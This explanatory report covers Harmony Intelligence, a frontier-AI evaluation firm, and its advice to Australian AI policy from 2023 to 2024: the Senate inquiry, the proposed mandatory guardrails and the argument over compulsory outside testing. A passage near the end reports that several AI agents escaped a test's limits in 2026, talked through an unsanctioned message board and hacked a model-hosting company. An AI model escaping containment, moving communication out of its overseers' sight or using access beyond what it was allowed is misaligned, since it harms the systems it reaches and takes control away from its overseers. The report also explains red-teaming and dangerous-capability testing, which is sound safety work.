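# Harmony Intelligence's input to Australian AI policy

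## The company and the 2023 consultation on safe and responsible AI

Harmony Intelligence is a small Australian-American technology company that Soroush Pour and Alex Browne founded in 2023. It began by testing advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, working for AI developers and governments, and turned to cyber defence in 2025. In its testing years the Australian government was working out whether AI needed laws of its own, and Pour, the chief executive, urged politicians and officials to prepare for catastrophic risks from the most capable systems. Three official processes were open to that advice:

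- From June to August 2023 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources ("the department") consulted the public on safe and responsible AI.
- In March 2024 the Senate set up a Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, which reported that November.
- In September 2024 the government proposed "mandatory guardrails", ten legal duties for those who develop or deploy high-risk AI.

Most of the company's publicly available advice comes from the Senate inquiry. Pour gave evidence there in August 2024, alongside Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, an Australian policy charity. Good Ancestors Policy's background page, *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*, links to the company's written opening statement. The other public sources are a media release that quotes Pour, a conference talk, and a few mentions by other organisations.

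### The company in 2023 and 2024

Pour and Browne met at Duke University and later worked together at the American startup Plaid, where both were among the first 20 employees. Pour set up Plaid's first cybersecurity team, then ran technology at the biotech startup Vow. Browne went on to build blockchain and machine-learning systems. These details come from Harmony Intelligence's March 2025 funding announcement.

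The best account of the company in its early days is *Third-Party Evals*, a lightning talk from October 2024 (Pour, 2024). Pour described a "one year old public benefit company", a form in which the mission ranks equally with returns to shareholders. It had four research engineers and worked only on catastrophic risk. Its clients and partners included two leading AI labs, a major government and a research grant maker. A typical project measured one specific danger in one frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability). Pour did not name the clients or say what any of them did with the results.

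By Pour's account, the company focused mainly on cyber risks and on autonomy, meaning how much a model can do without a person directing it. An early job advertisement, *Harmony Intelligence is Hiring!*, listed a broader set of interests: cybersecurity, biosecurity, persuasion and manipulation, and "self-exfiltration and self-replication", meaning a model copying itself off its developer's machines and multiplying elsewhere. A media release, Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* (2024), added election manipulation and loss of control.

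Pour counted two papers among the first year's achievements. One was on automated red-teaming, which uses software to find attacks on a model. The other, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), was a joint project with MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It collected existing lists of AI risks into one public database. Pour and James Dao, both of Harmony Intelligence, were among its ten authors. The team screened 7,945 records and found 43 documents that qualified. Expert recommendations have since brought the total to 74, from which the team has extracted 1,725 risks. The team labels each risk by its cause (human or AI, intended or not, before or after deployment) and by the type of harm, in seven broad domains that run from discrimination to weapons development. The repository gives evaluators a list of risks to consider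 but does not estimate how likely any of them is.

The company also did some work for the Australian government. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names it as one of five sources of technical expertise for Australia's part in an international exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Pour was also an invited speaker at the 2024 Australian AI Safety Forum, which a deputy secretary of the department opened, according to the Gradient Institute (2024), a nonprofit research body whose staff helped organise the forum. So officials knew of the company by then, but this doesn't show whether they had heard of it when they began writing AI policy in 2023.

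### Evaluations, red-teaming and third-party evaluators

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help a criminal break into a hospital's network. An evaluator could build a mock network from virtual machines, have the model attack it repeatedly, and count how often it gets in, wiping the machines before each new run. A red team would test the model's safeguards by looking for wording that makes it comply with requests the developer has trained it to refuse. An organisation that does either job on a model it did not build is a third-party evaluator.

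If people with ordinary tools break in just as often as those using the model, the number of break-ins means little. Pour therefore emphasised "human baseline" trials, which measure how much the model adds to what people could already do. Pour also complained that many evaluations measure things nobody much cares about, so even an alarming score changes no one's mind.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier AI developers, says outside assessors can confirm a developer's safety claims, use methods independent of the developer's own, and supply expertise the developer lacks. OpenAI similarly describes such evaluations as additional evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Both descriptions come from developers, and both leave the developer to decide when an outside assessor is appropriate. That was the normal arrangement in 2024, but Pour wanted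 evaluations to become compulsory.

Pour acknowledged that the science of evaluations was "still really weak", with no principled way to choose which risks to measure and little basis for confidence that a set of tests had covered them. These weaknesses would limit the effectiveness of any law that required such tests. Pour's company sold evaluations. Its staff had practical experience of testing frontier models, which is a good reason to listen to their advice, but they also stood to gain if governments required more testing.

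### The discussion paper of June 2023

Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, opened the consultation on 1 June 2023 with a discussion paper on regulation and a scientific report on generative AI. In the launch statement, *Safe and responsible AI*, Husic called the subject a "balancing act" and asked whether Australia's existing safeguards were fit for purpose.

The discussion paper asked the public 20 questions, which the law firm Cornwalls reproduced in full in *Mind the Gap*. The paper centred on a "risk-based approach", under which the duties on an AI system grow with the danger it poses. Many of the questions covered general matters such as definitions, transparency, public trust and the government's own use of AI. A few were closely related to testing frontier models. Question 13 asked what changes Australia's "conformity infrastructure", the standards, laboratories and certifiers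 used to check whether products meet requirements, would need in order to support assurance of AI. Question 19 asked how a risk-based approach could apply to general-purpose systems such as large language models. Question 20 asked whether the approach should be voluntary or mandatory, and whether it should bind developers, deployers or both.

Question 19 was hard to answer because a language model has no single use. The department's examples of "high risk" were surgical robots and self-driving cars, whose uses are known, so one can ask what happens if they fail. Assigning a language model to a risk tier means either guessing at everything people might do with it or judging it by its capabilities, which someone would have to test.

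Responses were originally due by 26 July, but the consultation stayed open until 4 August, according to the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024). The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received 510 submissions. Its *Published responses* page gives the number of public submissions as 447 in the index and 448 in the introduction; the rest were private. The department also counted 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables.

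Neither Harmony Intelligence nor Pour individually appears to have made a submission. They may have made a private one, but the dates make this less likely, because the company was one year old in October 2024 and so was still being set up while the consultation was open. Pour's summary of the first year mentions the Senate hearing and regular conversations with policymakers, but no written submission.

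### How others argued frontier risk

Other people presented arguments about frontier models to the department in 2023. Some of them later spoke at the same events as Pour, but what they wrote is evidence only of their own views.

In *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, McCalman, Caetano and colleagues (2023) at the Gradient Institute made the most developed argument, which distinguished two kinds of risk. Application risk comes from using AI for a particular job. For instance, a face recognition system may work badly for some groups of people. Existing discrimination or consumer protection law can deal with much of this risk. Development risk is present in a model before anyone uses it. They objected that the discussion paper did not acknowledge development risk.

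McCalman and colleagues argued that regulation has to begin with a frontier model's development, as it does for medicines and genetically modified organisms, because controls on particular uses come too late. In their account, new abilities appear as developers train a model with more computing power, rather than being designed one by one. Some are harmless (unscrambling words) and some are dangerous (help with making chemical weapons). Nobody can predict which abilities will appear, and testing before release may miss some. A dangerous ability that goes unnoticed stays in the model until a user's prompt brings it out. They therefore wanted developers to bear the burden of proving that a model posed no danger to public safety before releasing it.

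If failing to find a dangerous ability does not show that it is absent, it is hard to see how any developer could meet the burden, and McCalman and colleagues did not really resolve this difficulty. The analogy with medicines seems stronger as an argument about who should carry the burden than as a guide to what would count as proof. They left the line between acceptable and unacceptable models to global safety standards that nobody had yet written, and recommended that Australia invest in those standards and in ways to verify compliance. They also wanted the government to lead international coordination, perhaps by sponsoring a resolution at the United Nations General Assembly, and to convene a properly funded body of technical experts at home.

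Good Ancestors asked for some of the same things in broader terms. In its submission, summarised in Good Ancestors Policy's *Safe and Responsible AI*, the charity called on the government to acknowledge catastrophic and existential risks, fund safety research, and establish an Australian lab to assess AI models and build safe ones. It also proposed legal changes so that people could be held accountable for harm that AI causes.

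The charity ran workshops to help members of the public write submissions, and it supported an open letter to Husic from Australians for AI Safety, a group of experts and organisations for whom Sadler acted as spokesperson. The release that accompanied the letter, *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, took a sharper tone. It accused the minister of dismissing catastrophic harm as "darkly negative", and included a complaint from an attendee at a Melbourne forum that the government had produced a 42-page paper without mentioning the main thing people were talking about. About a fifth of all submissions came from individuals. The workshops probably contributed to some of those, so the figure is an imperfect guide to how worried the wider public was.

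### The interim response of January 2024

The government replied on 17 January 2024. It now accepted that existing regulation did not sufficiently address the risks of AI, and it named frontier models alongside high-risk applications. Critics had found no acknowledgement of this problem in the discussion paper. The government also accepted that frontier and general-purpose models might need their own duties, covering how companies build, release and use them. It reported that submitters broadly thought voluntary commitments from companies were not enough, and that some worried self-assessment would underestimate risk.

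The government's promises were more cautious. It undertook to consult on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, covering testing, transparency and accountability. Testing could include internal and external tests before and after release, "for example, by independent experts", as well as continuing audits. This fairly describes a third-party evaluator's work, but it appeared only as an option. The document was also inconsistent about the commitment. In one passage the government is considering "what" mandatory safeguards are appropriate, and in a later one it is considering "whether" they are. In the accompanying statement, *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic spoke of possible requirements for high-risk settings and did not mention frontier models.

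The immediate measures were voluntary or temporary. The National AI Centre, a government body that supports the AI industry, would work with business on a voluntary AI Safety Standard, and the department would look at voluntary labelling of AI-generated material. The government pointed to $75.7 million for AI in the 2023–24 Budget, listing centres to help small businesses adopt AI, a wider remit for the National AI Centre, and graduate training. None of the listed items was for testing frontier models.

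The government relied mainly on international cooperation to address frontier models, which companies overseas were building. Australia had signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first global AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and had agreed with other governments and companies to test the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks. The government noted that Britain and the United States were setting up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, to support this work. It did not propose an Australian institute, but it offered a temporary expert group to advise on the guardrails and said it might consider a permanent advisory body in future.

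## Testimony to the Senate committee, August 2024

The government's interim response had offered a temporary expert group but no Australian AI safety institute. About ten weeks later, on 26 March 2024, the Senate set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, which gave Pour and Sadler a public forum to ask for an institute.

The Australian Senate's *Chapter 1* (2024), the introduction to the committee's final report, lists the inquiry's seven topics, which ranged from recent trends in generative AI to "bias, discrimination and error", threats to democracy, and the environment. None mentioned frontier models or catastrophic harm. The inquiry was about the uptake of AI, while Pour's company studied what models can do, regardless of who uses them. Two of the topics suited him better: how other countries were reducing the risks of AI, and how to foster a responsible AI industry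 in Australia. His case for an institute addressed both.

Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party chaired the committee, and David Shoebridge of the Greens was deputy chair. The Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) lists four other members at the time of the hearing: Lisa Darmanin (Labor), James McGrath and Linda Reynolds (both from the opposition Coalition) and the independent David Pocock. Varun Ghosh of Labor was a participating member. Labor held two of the six full seats, so most members had no party reason to defend the minister, Ed Husic.

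Catastrophic risk was a small part of what the committee heard. The committee received 245 public submissions and held six hearings between May and September 2024. Its witnesses included voice actors, nurses, trade unions, doctors and the electoral commissioner, and much of its final report is about copyright, jobs, health care and automated decisions.

The final report defines frontier models as general-purpose systems "with capabilities that could severely threaten public safety and global security". Its examples of such capabilities are designing chemical weapons, exploiting flaws in safety-critical software, producing persuasive disinformation at scale and evading human control. This definition is awkward to apply because nobody can tell whether a new model meets it until someone has tested the model. Pour and Sadler wanted Australia to have a public body to do that testing.

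### The submission and the hearing

Harmony Intelligence made a written submission to the inquiry, listed as number 58 in the Australian Senate's *Appendix 1*. Good Ancestors (number 105), Australians for AI Safety (number 96) and Peter Slattery, lead author of *The AI Risk Repository*, made separate submissions. Harmony Intelligence later supplied an opening statement and answered senators' further questions in writing. The Senate publishes the submissions and the Hansard transcripts of the hearings on the committee's website.

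Pour appeared with Sadler on Friday 16 August 2024 at Parliament House in Canberra. The Senate witness list for that day begins with three of the largest AI companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The two advocates come next, followed by three government bodies that included the officials responsible for AI policy. The last of these was the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Sadler and Pour's evidence starts about five and a half hours into the recording, about 27 minutes after the start of Microsoft's.

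Later that month, Australians for AI Safety issued a media release about the hearing. It mentions Pour's testimony and then quotes him, but does not present the quotation as a transcript. The four quoted sentences read like a statement prepared for the press, so they are best treated as his public position that month rather than as his evidence to the senators.

### Pour's argument

In a statement that Australians for AI Safety released, Pour said the next generation of AI models "could pose grave risks to public ...". He said Australian businesses and researchers had world-leading skills but received "far too little support from the Australian government". He called on the government to urgently create an AI safety institute, which he said would help build "a powerful new export industry" and make Australia relevant internationally. He warned that the results could be catastrophic if the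 government failed to do the work needed to remove the risks.

The same release describes Harmony Intelligence's field as "societal-scale risks", with four examples: election manipulation, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of control. In the first three, a person uses a model to do harm. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. The list describes what the company worked on and does not claim that the models of August 2024 were already capable of all four. The warning in Pour's statement was about future models.

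Pour's requests were modest given that he thought a catastrophe was possible. In the statement, he asked for an institute and more support for Australian firms and researchers. He did not ask there for licences, a ban, or a legal duty to test models before release, although he did want evaluations to become compulsory.

AI safety institutes usually have no regulatory powers. An Australian one could test a model, if the developer gave it access, and warn ministers about what it found, but it could not stop an American company from releasing the model. It would remove a risk only if a developer or a government acted on its findings. The better argument for Pour's request is that a government can't regulate a danger it can't measure, so the institute has to come before the law, or at least alongside it.

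### The wider case for an institute

Sadler's evidence was about how the public service was organised. He praised Australia's existing National AI Centre, which promotes the use of AI, but told the committee that a body focused on adoption has a "competing requirement with safety". He wanted an institute on the British model, "tasked specifically to think about these frontier safety risks with next generation models". The passage is on page 51 of the day's Hansard, and Pocock (2024) quoted it in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* when the committee reported.

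The British model, the AI Safety Institute, was less than a year old. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described it as the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest. According to Australians for AI Safety, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore had also moved to create institutes by August 2024. The group added that in the Seoul Declaration that May, Australia had committed to "create or expand" such institutes, and that Husic had not said how it would do so.

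In its submission, Good Ancestors proposed that the institute evaluate advanced AI systems, drive research on the safety of frontier systems, and work with its counterparts abroad. According to Good Ancestors Policy's summary, the charity also proposed changing Australia's biosecurity import rules to require safety screening of synthetic DNA, which could be done without an institute. Screening would make it harder for someone to turn a model's advice into a biological weapon, however capable the model was. There is no sign that Pour also proposed this.

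Microsoft gave the idea some support. Lee Hickin, its AI technology and policy lead for Asia, told the committee that safety institutes were appearing around the world and that Australia could join their network. He stressed learning, skills and the value to Australian industry of being represented, and did not mention catastrophe in his quoted remarks. Microsoft's support shows that the proposal appealed to people who did not necessarily share Pour's fears. It is weak evidence that those fears are justified, and a large AI company gives up little by welcoming a body that cannot regulate it.

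In Submission 96, a joint letter from Australians for AI Safety, more than 40 Australian AI experts, like Pour, called for an institute, arguing that Australia had not yet positioned itself to learn from or contribute to global safety work. They wrote that too often "lessons are learned only after something goes wrong", which they considered unacceptable for systems that might match or surpass human abilities. The release quotes the letter without naming the signatories, so it is unclear whether Pour was one of them.

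At least one trade publication, Australian Manufacturing, repeated the release's main points as news in *AI experts urge creation of National AI Safety Institute*.

### The senators' questions

Witnesses can take a question "on notice", which means that they answer it in writing after the hearing. Sadler and Pour did this with five subjects, and the Australian Senate recorded their replies within two weeks:

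| Subject | Senator who asked | Reply received |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace participation | Sheldon | 29 August |
| Regulating deepfakes | Pocock | 29 August |
| Funding and structure of an AI safety institute | Pocock | 29 August |
| Engaging government on AI safety issues that cut across portfolios | Shoebridge | 29 August |
| How the Canadian and EU AI acts would apply in Australia | Shoebridge | 30 August |

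Good Ancestors and Harmony Intelligence answered all five questions jointly. The company therefore put its name to a legal comparison and a reply on how an institute should work, but neither can be attributed to Pour alone. Two of the subjects, workplaces and deepfakes, were not closely related to testing frontier models. The senators seem to have treated the pair partly as general experts on AI.

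When Shoebridge asked his legal question, the European Union's AI Act had just come into force and Canada was considering a law of its own. The Australian government would publish its mandatory guardrails the following month. Pocock also raised the EU law that day, asking the department about a fact sheet on it.

Pocock was the senator most visibly interested in an institute. He was concerned that Husic was creating temporary advisory bodies and had taken no steps towards a permanent one. After hearing evidence about what Canada and Britain spent on their institutes, he replied, "That seems very doable to me". Australians for AI Safety reported the remark but did not give the sums or say which witness had supplied them. The term of one of these temporary bodies, the expert group, ended in September 2024, as Pocock pointed out in his comments on the final report.

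It is less clear how much he had agreed to, because the British and Canadian institutes have very different budgets. When Pocock returned to the comparison in 2026, *AI on a budget*, a report by the news agency AAP, put the British institute's budget at $120 million a year and the Canadian one's at $50 million over five years, about a twelfth as much each year. The committee may have had different figures in 2024, but if the proportions were similar, a senator could find the Canadian sum perfectly doable and still be far from agreeing to fund the British model that Sadler wanted.

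### The evidence for the warning

Pour's safety argument depended on a forecast about future models. His published statement gives no test result, date or probability. The release instead cites opinion research to support its call for an institute. A Lowy Institute poll had found that more than half of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. In research from the University of Queensland, 80% of respondents regarded AI risk as a global priority, and most wanted the government to focus on preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes.

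Polls like these support Sadler's argument in the release that the government would miss its economic goals for AI unless Australians believed it was working to make AI safe. The government had already accepted part of this argument. Its 2023 discussion paper, which the Australian Senate quoted, attributed Australia's low adoption of AI partly to low public trust. Such polls cannot show whether the next model will help someone attack a power station.

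Experts disagreed about the forecast, as the British government acknowledged when it launched its institute. It wrote that some risks were already harming people, while the existence of others was "more contentious and polarising". Pour's own field of evaluations could not resolve the dispute, and two months after the hearing he described its science as still very weak.

Because of this weakness, Pour could not have shown the committee that a catastrophe was likely, nor could anyone have given the senators much assurance that the next models would be safe. A country in that position has good reason to pay for better tests. An institute could be worth its cost even if the worst outcomes were improbable, provided its work meaningfully reduced the risk. The case for urgency also depends on how soon the dangerous models would arrive.

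Later events have supported some of the four fears more than others. The fear of election manipulation was tested early, because the Senate extended the inquiry so that the committee could consider the American election of November 2024. The committee concluded that AI did not appear to have significantly affected the election. Some of the more notable incidents, including fake videos of ballot fraud and hoax bomb threats, involved no AI-generated content. The committee still wanted Australia to keep watching for deepfakes, and one election is weak evidence of what better models might do.

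Pour's warning looks much stronger on cyberattacks and loss of control. UK Parliament's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a committee's letter to Britain's AI minister, describes how several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test in July 2026. They communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In 2024 a senator could reasonably have thought such an event speculative.

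The incident also shows that evaluations carry risk, because it began during a test. A body that tests for dangerous abilities needs to be able to contain them, which takes money and skilled staff. The incident does not show how much AI helps a human criminal, which Pour's "human baseline" trials were meant to measure.

### The export argument

Pour claimed that an institute would help create an export industry. The release cited a recent report that the global AI assurance industry, meaning companies that work to ensure AI is safe, could be worth US$276 billion by the end of the decade.

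The figure deserves little weight as Australians for AI Safety presented it. The text of the release omits the report's author, its method and the size of the industry in 2024, so a reader cannot judge how much growth the forecast assumes. "Worth" might mean annual sales or the value of the companies. The category is also very broad. It could include both checking a bank's lending software for bias and testing whether a frontier model can help to make a weapon, and Harmony Intelligence did only the second kind of work. The figure is also a global total. One per cent of it would be US$2.76 billion, but the release gives no basis for estimating Australia's share.

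A public institute could plausibly help exporters by hiring local firms to run tests, training specialists who later join or start companies, and giving Australians a part in designing the methods that other countries adopt. It could equally do the testing itself and compete with those firms for the same few engineers. The main customers for frontier evaluations were developers based overseas, who could buy from a supplier anywhere. Their demand would depend heavily on whether the laws in their largest markets required outside tests, and an Australian institute could influence those laws only indirectly.

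Harmony Intelligence had found prominent clients and partners within about a year, without help from an Australian institute. This supports Pour's point about Australian skills but weakens the idea that exporters were waiting for an institute, since a small firm with Australian roots could already find this kind of work. Pour claimed only that an institute would "help", which is easier to defend than the very large number in the release.

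A national institute might also have given Harmony Intelligence a customer, a source of trained staff or credibility with other buyers. The release describes the company's business plainly, so its commercial interest was not hidden. But the senators would have needed an estimate of the benefit to Australia from someone without such an interest. The company's turn to cyber defence in 2025 may have had many causes, but it does not suggest that the testing market was growing as fast as the forecast implied.

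## The 2024 proposal for mandatory guardrails

On 5 September 2024, about three weeks after Pour and Sadler gave evidence, Husic and the department opened a second consultation, centred on the department's *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), which set out the ten guardrails in detail. The department now addressed the subject that critics had found missing from its 2023 paper, giving the "potential for catastrophic harm, such as via weaponisation" as one reason for preventive rules. It also discussed loss of control over AI agents, but said the likelihood and severity were unclear.

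For a company like Harmony Intelligence, much depended on whether the law would oblige developers to let outsiders test their models.

### Which AI would count as high-risk

The department proposed two ways a system could count as high-risk. One depends on what the system is for. An organisation would consider possible harm to people's rights, health, safety and legal position, to groups, and to society, and then how severe and widespread that harm could be. Software that decides whether someone is suitable for a job would count as high-risk, while software that pre-fills payroll forms probably would not.

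The other route is for general-purpose AI (GPAI), meaning models that people can use or adapt for many purposes. Question 19 of the 2023 paper was about how to regulate them. The department now proposed to apply the guardrails to all GPAI models, reasoning that by the time a harm is foreseeable it may be too late to prevent it.

The department had not quite settled on this position. Elsewhere in the paper, the category "relates only to advanced, highly-capable GPAI models". The department also asked whether to use a threshold instead, such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, or to take advice from a scientific panel.

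The advantage of a blanket rule is that nobody has to test a model to find out whether the law covers it, but the rule also covers a good deal of harmless software. The University of Sydney asked whether "high-risk" would include every system built on a GPAI model, such as the university's own chatbots, or only the models themselves. The Australian Information Industry Association, the technology industry's main lobby group, made a similar complaint in its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) and criticised the European Union's computing threshold for confusing computing power with risk.

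Computing power could still serve as a rough first filter, with heavier duties for the models that most need them. The EU's AI Act already had two such tiers, with basic duties for all GPAI models and further duties for those that pose "systemic risk".

### From testing to certificate

If the guardrails became law, guardrail 2 would require an American developer releasing a new language model in Australia to identify and reduce the model's known and foreseeable risks, including those arising from its customers' likely uses. Guardrail 4 would require the developer to test the model before release and monitor it afterwards. For general-purpose AI, the testing includes red-teaming (adversarial testing) to find dangerous and unintended abilities. The developer would also have to evaluate the model's training data, architecture and weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

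Harmony Intelligence did much the same kind of testing as the proposal called for, but the proposal would leave developers a lot of discretion over the tests. A developer checking whether its model could help with cyberattacks, for example, could choose the mock networks, the number of attempts and the score that counts as alarming. The department wanted "specific, objective and measurable" metrics and pointed to technical standards, but it set no pass mark for dangerous abilities. It said a developer that found a very severe risk ought to "reconsider whether to deploy", which leaves the decision with the developer.

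Guardrail 9 would require the developer to record its testing methods and results and to give them to the authorities on request. Any organisation training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous abilities would also have to tell the government about the training run.

Guardrail 10 would require a conformity assessment, a check that the developer has met its legal duties, before release, periodically afterwards, and after any change that significantly affected compliance. The developer, a third party, a government body or a regulator could do the assessment. The department did not choose between them, and said the best choice might differ in the short and long term, depending on how many organisations had the expertise. A developer that passed would receive a certificate it could show to the public.

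The assessment would rely on the developer's own records, so even an outside assessor might certify the model without running it. As drafted, the proposal did not require outsiders to do either the testing or the assessment, so the American developer might design and run the tests, judge the results and certify itself. But it could no longer skip testing, and a regulator could later read its records of what it had done.

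Until the proposed guardrails became law, companies could follow the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024). Its first nine guardrails closely matched the proposed mandatory ones, but its tenth was about consulting the people a system affects rather than conformity assessment. The first version was mainly for businesses that use AI, and the department left the more complex guidance for developers to the next version, so the standard had little guidance for anyone testing a frontier model.

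### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The department offered three legal options:

- **Option 1** would amend existing laws, sector by sector.
- **Option 2** would create framework legislation that defines high-risk AI and the guardrails once. The duties would take effect only when other laws were amended to refer to them, and existing regulators would enforce them.
- **Option 3** would create a new AI Act with its own enforceable duties and an independent regulator, leaving out areas where existing law already does the job.

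The choice among the three options could matter more to the American developer than the wording of guardrail 4. Many Australian laws bind the business that uses an AI model rather than the company that built it. Option 1 could introduce duties before release only where a sector's law already allowed for them, as the law on medicines does. The department warned that option 2 might also fail to reach developers, because it would depend on the same laws. Option 3 was designed to reach them directly, so anyone who wanted compulsory testing of frontier models had a strong reason to prefer it. The Senate committee made its own choice among the three that November.

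### What Harmony Intelligence said

No published submission from Harmony Intelligence to this consultation has been found. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received more than 300 submissions but did not publish them all, so the company may have made one that is not public. Most submitters agreed to publication, and the department warned that technical problems might have kept some responses off its website. The Social Policy Group's *Submission to the Australian Government's public consultation on introducing mandatory guardrails* (2024) was made on behalf of Harmony Alliance, a different organisation, and draws on consultations with migrant and refugee women.

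The consultation ran for four weeks and closed on 4 October, according to Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2024). Good Ancestors, in its background page *Mandatory Guardrails*, said this left no time to coordinate the views of Australians for AI Safety. In its own submission, Good Ancestors supported meaningful duties for frontier developers but argued that a single set of guardrails for all AI would regulate some of it too much, some too little, or both. It is unclear whether Pour agreed.

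The company's closest public statement is Pour's lightning talk, dated 24 October 2024. Pour was addressing researchers, not government, and did not mention the guardrails. Pour called it "a big issue" that evaluations were still voluntary, and wanted evaluations and audits to become "on some level, mandatory" so that AI labs would have an incentive to do and prioritise them.

"On some level" could mean that every developer should test its models, that only the largest developers should, or that outsiders should do the testing. Guardrail 4 would have satisfied the least demanding of these readings. The mention of audits suggests that Pour wanted some check on developers' own work, but Pour did not specify in the talk who should carry it out.

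### Compulsory tests and weak science

Immediately after calling for compulsory evaluations, Pour said the science behind them was still very weak. If the tests are poor, a legal duty to run them could produce paperwork and false confidence. Lawmakers might also write immature methods into law just as researchers were improving them.

The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (HTI, 2024) pointed to a discouraging example, a 2021 New York City law that requires impartial bias audits of hiring algorithms. Later studies found that companies had sidestepped the requirements and failed to publish audits with poor results.

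One reply is that making tests mandatory would improve the science. Developers have little reason to pay for voluntary tests that might delay their products, and a legal duty would bring money and people into the field. This argument fits Pour's point about incentives, although Pour did not offer it as an answer to the problem. The New York case shows the limits of the argument, since companies may buy the cheapest audit that satisfies the law.

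A better reply is that weak tests can still give useful warnings. If a model repeatedly breaks into a realistic mock network that people with ordinary tools cannot get into, officials should want to know, even if the science of testing is immature. If the model fails to break in, the tester may have set the wrong task or not tried hard enough. A sensible law would therefore take alarming results seriously and give little weight to reassuring ones. It would require developers to test their models, disclose the methods and results, and act on signs of danger, but it would not declare any model safe.

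Guardrails 2, 4 and 9 fit this approach fairly well, but the public certificate under guardrail 10 fits it badly. It would show only that a developer had followed the rules, but many people would probably read it as a promise that the model was safe.

The approach also needs outside evaluators, because a developer that must act on bad results has a motive not to find any. HTI took a similar view on guardrail 10. It accepted that there was no agreed way to audit AI and that no Australian industry had mature AI auditing, but held that self-assessment alone would not be enough. It suggested that third-party auditors assess most high-risk systems and that the regulator assess the riskiest. Pour similarly advised fellow evaluators to make incremental progress with labs and governments, and not to give up because the "gold plated version" is out of reach.

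### Objections to compulsory testing

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, made the broadest objection and ruled out option 3. Its *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) argued that officials should weigh the harm a rule would prevent against the rule's drawbacks, including lost innovation. It also argued that they should compare AI with the real alternative rather than with a world free of risk, so a self-driving car, for example, should be judged against a competent human driver. For GPAI, the commission advised waiting to see what risks emerged, because rules based on speculative harms were likely to be ineffective or too strict.

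The commission's method of comparison is good and uses the same idea as Pour's "human baseline" trials. Applying it to a GPAI model would require similar trials, so the commission's own reasoning supports testing, though not necessarily compulsory testing. Its advice to wait is less convincing for catastrophic risks. The commission noted that existing law may be adequate where harms can be reversed and compensated, but the harm from a biological attack could be neither reversed nor compensated. The commission also didn't estimate the costs or benefits, so its submission can't show that compulsory testing would fail the commission's own test. *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), from the corporate regulator ASIC, supported preventive rules.

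The commission was more convincing when it said that Australia should usually follow international rules. Overseas companies build most of the highly capable models, and a test that only Australia required would add to their costs without necessarily revealing anything new. Good Ancestors argued instead that Australia should be "courageous" and use its rules to influence global behaviour, but a small market has limited power to do that on its own.

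Cost was also the main concern in Ai Group's *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024). The employers' organisation warned that small firms might have to hire compliance staff or consultants, and that sharing test data could expose trade secrets. It proposed grants, a phased start and a tiered certification scheme. The largest AI developers could easily afford to test their models. But the department's draft definition of a developer included anyone who "adapts" a model, so a small Australian firm that customised someone else's model might have had to do the same adversarial testing as the company that built it. The department recognised that the boundary was unclear and asked for advice on it.

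The Australian Information Industry Association objected specifically to compulsory third-party audits. It said there were no agreed professional standards for AI auditors, and no body to enforce them, in Australia or elsewhere. It wanted companies that were able to show compliance through their own internal processes to do so. The lack of standards it described is a good argument against requiring outside audits immediately, but a much weaker one against requiring them after a few years' preparation.

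Both sides had money at stake. The association's members included technology companies that might have to pay for audits, and Harmony Intelligence sold audits. Pour ended the talk by inviting anyone who needed evaluations or audits to get in touch. The admission that the science was weak is easier to trust than the call for mandatory rules, because admitting this did not help the company sell its services.

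Compulsory outside audits are rare in 2026. Illinois passed the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), but the audits do not begin until 2028. In Europe, the regulator can test models itself. Draft rules discussed by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute (2026) would give it access to model weights and everything a developer's employees can see.

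## What Parliament and the government did

The Senate committee published its final report in November 2024, three months after Pour and Sadler gave evidence. It recommended a dedicated AI law but not an AI safety institute. Over the next year and a half, the government set up an institute but did not proceed with a dedicated law.

### The committee's final report

The first three of the committee's 13 recommendations came closest to the compulsory testing that Pour wanted. Recommendation 1 was for a new law covering high-risk AI across the whole economy, which was the department's option 3. Recommendation 2 was to define high-risk AI by general principles, with an open-ended list of examples. Recommendation 3 was to put general-purpose models, such as large language models, on that list.

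The committee gave its reasons in chapter 2 of the Australian Senate's report, *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*. It rejected option 1 because amending one law at a time could leave gaps in rights and protections, and Parliament would have to keep amending many Acts as the technology changed. It saw some merit in option 2, and conceded that a new Act might duplicate existing duties.

Recommendation 3 mattered most for frontier models. It would hold their developers to "higher testing, transparency and accountability requirements" than those for many lower-risk uses of AI. The committee's main reasons, unlike Pour's, were the developers' secrecy and market power, their record of avoiding regulation, and their use of copyrighted works and personal data without consent.

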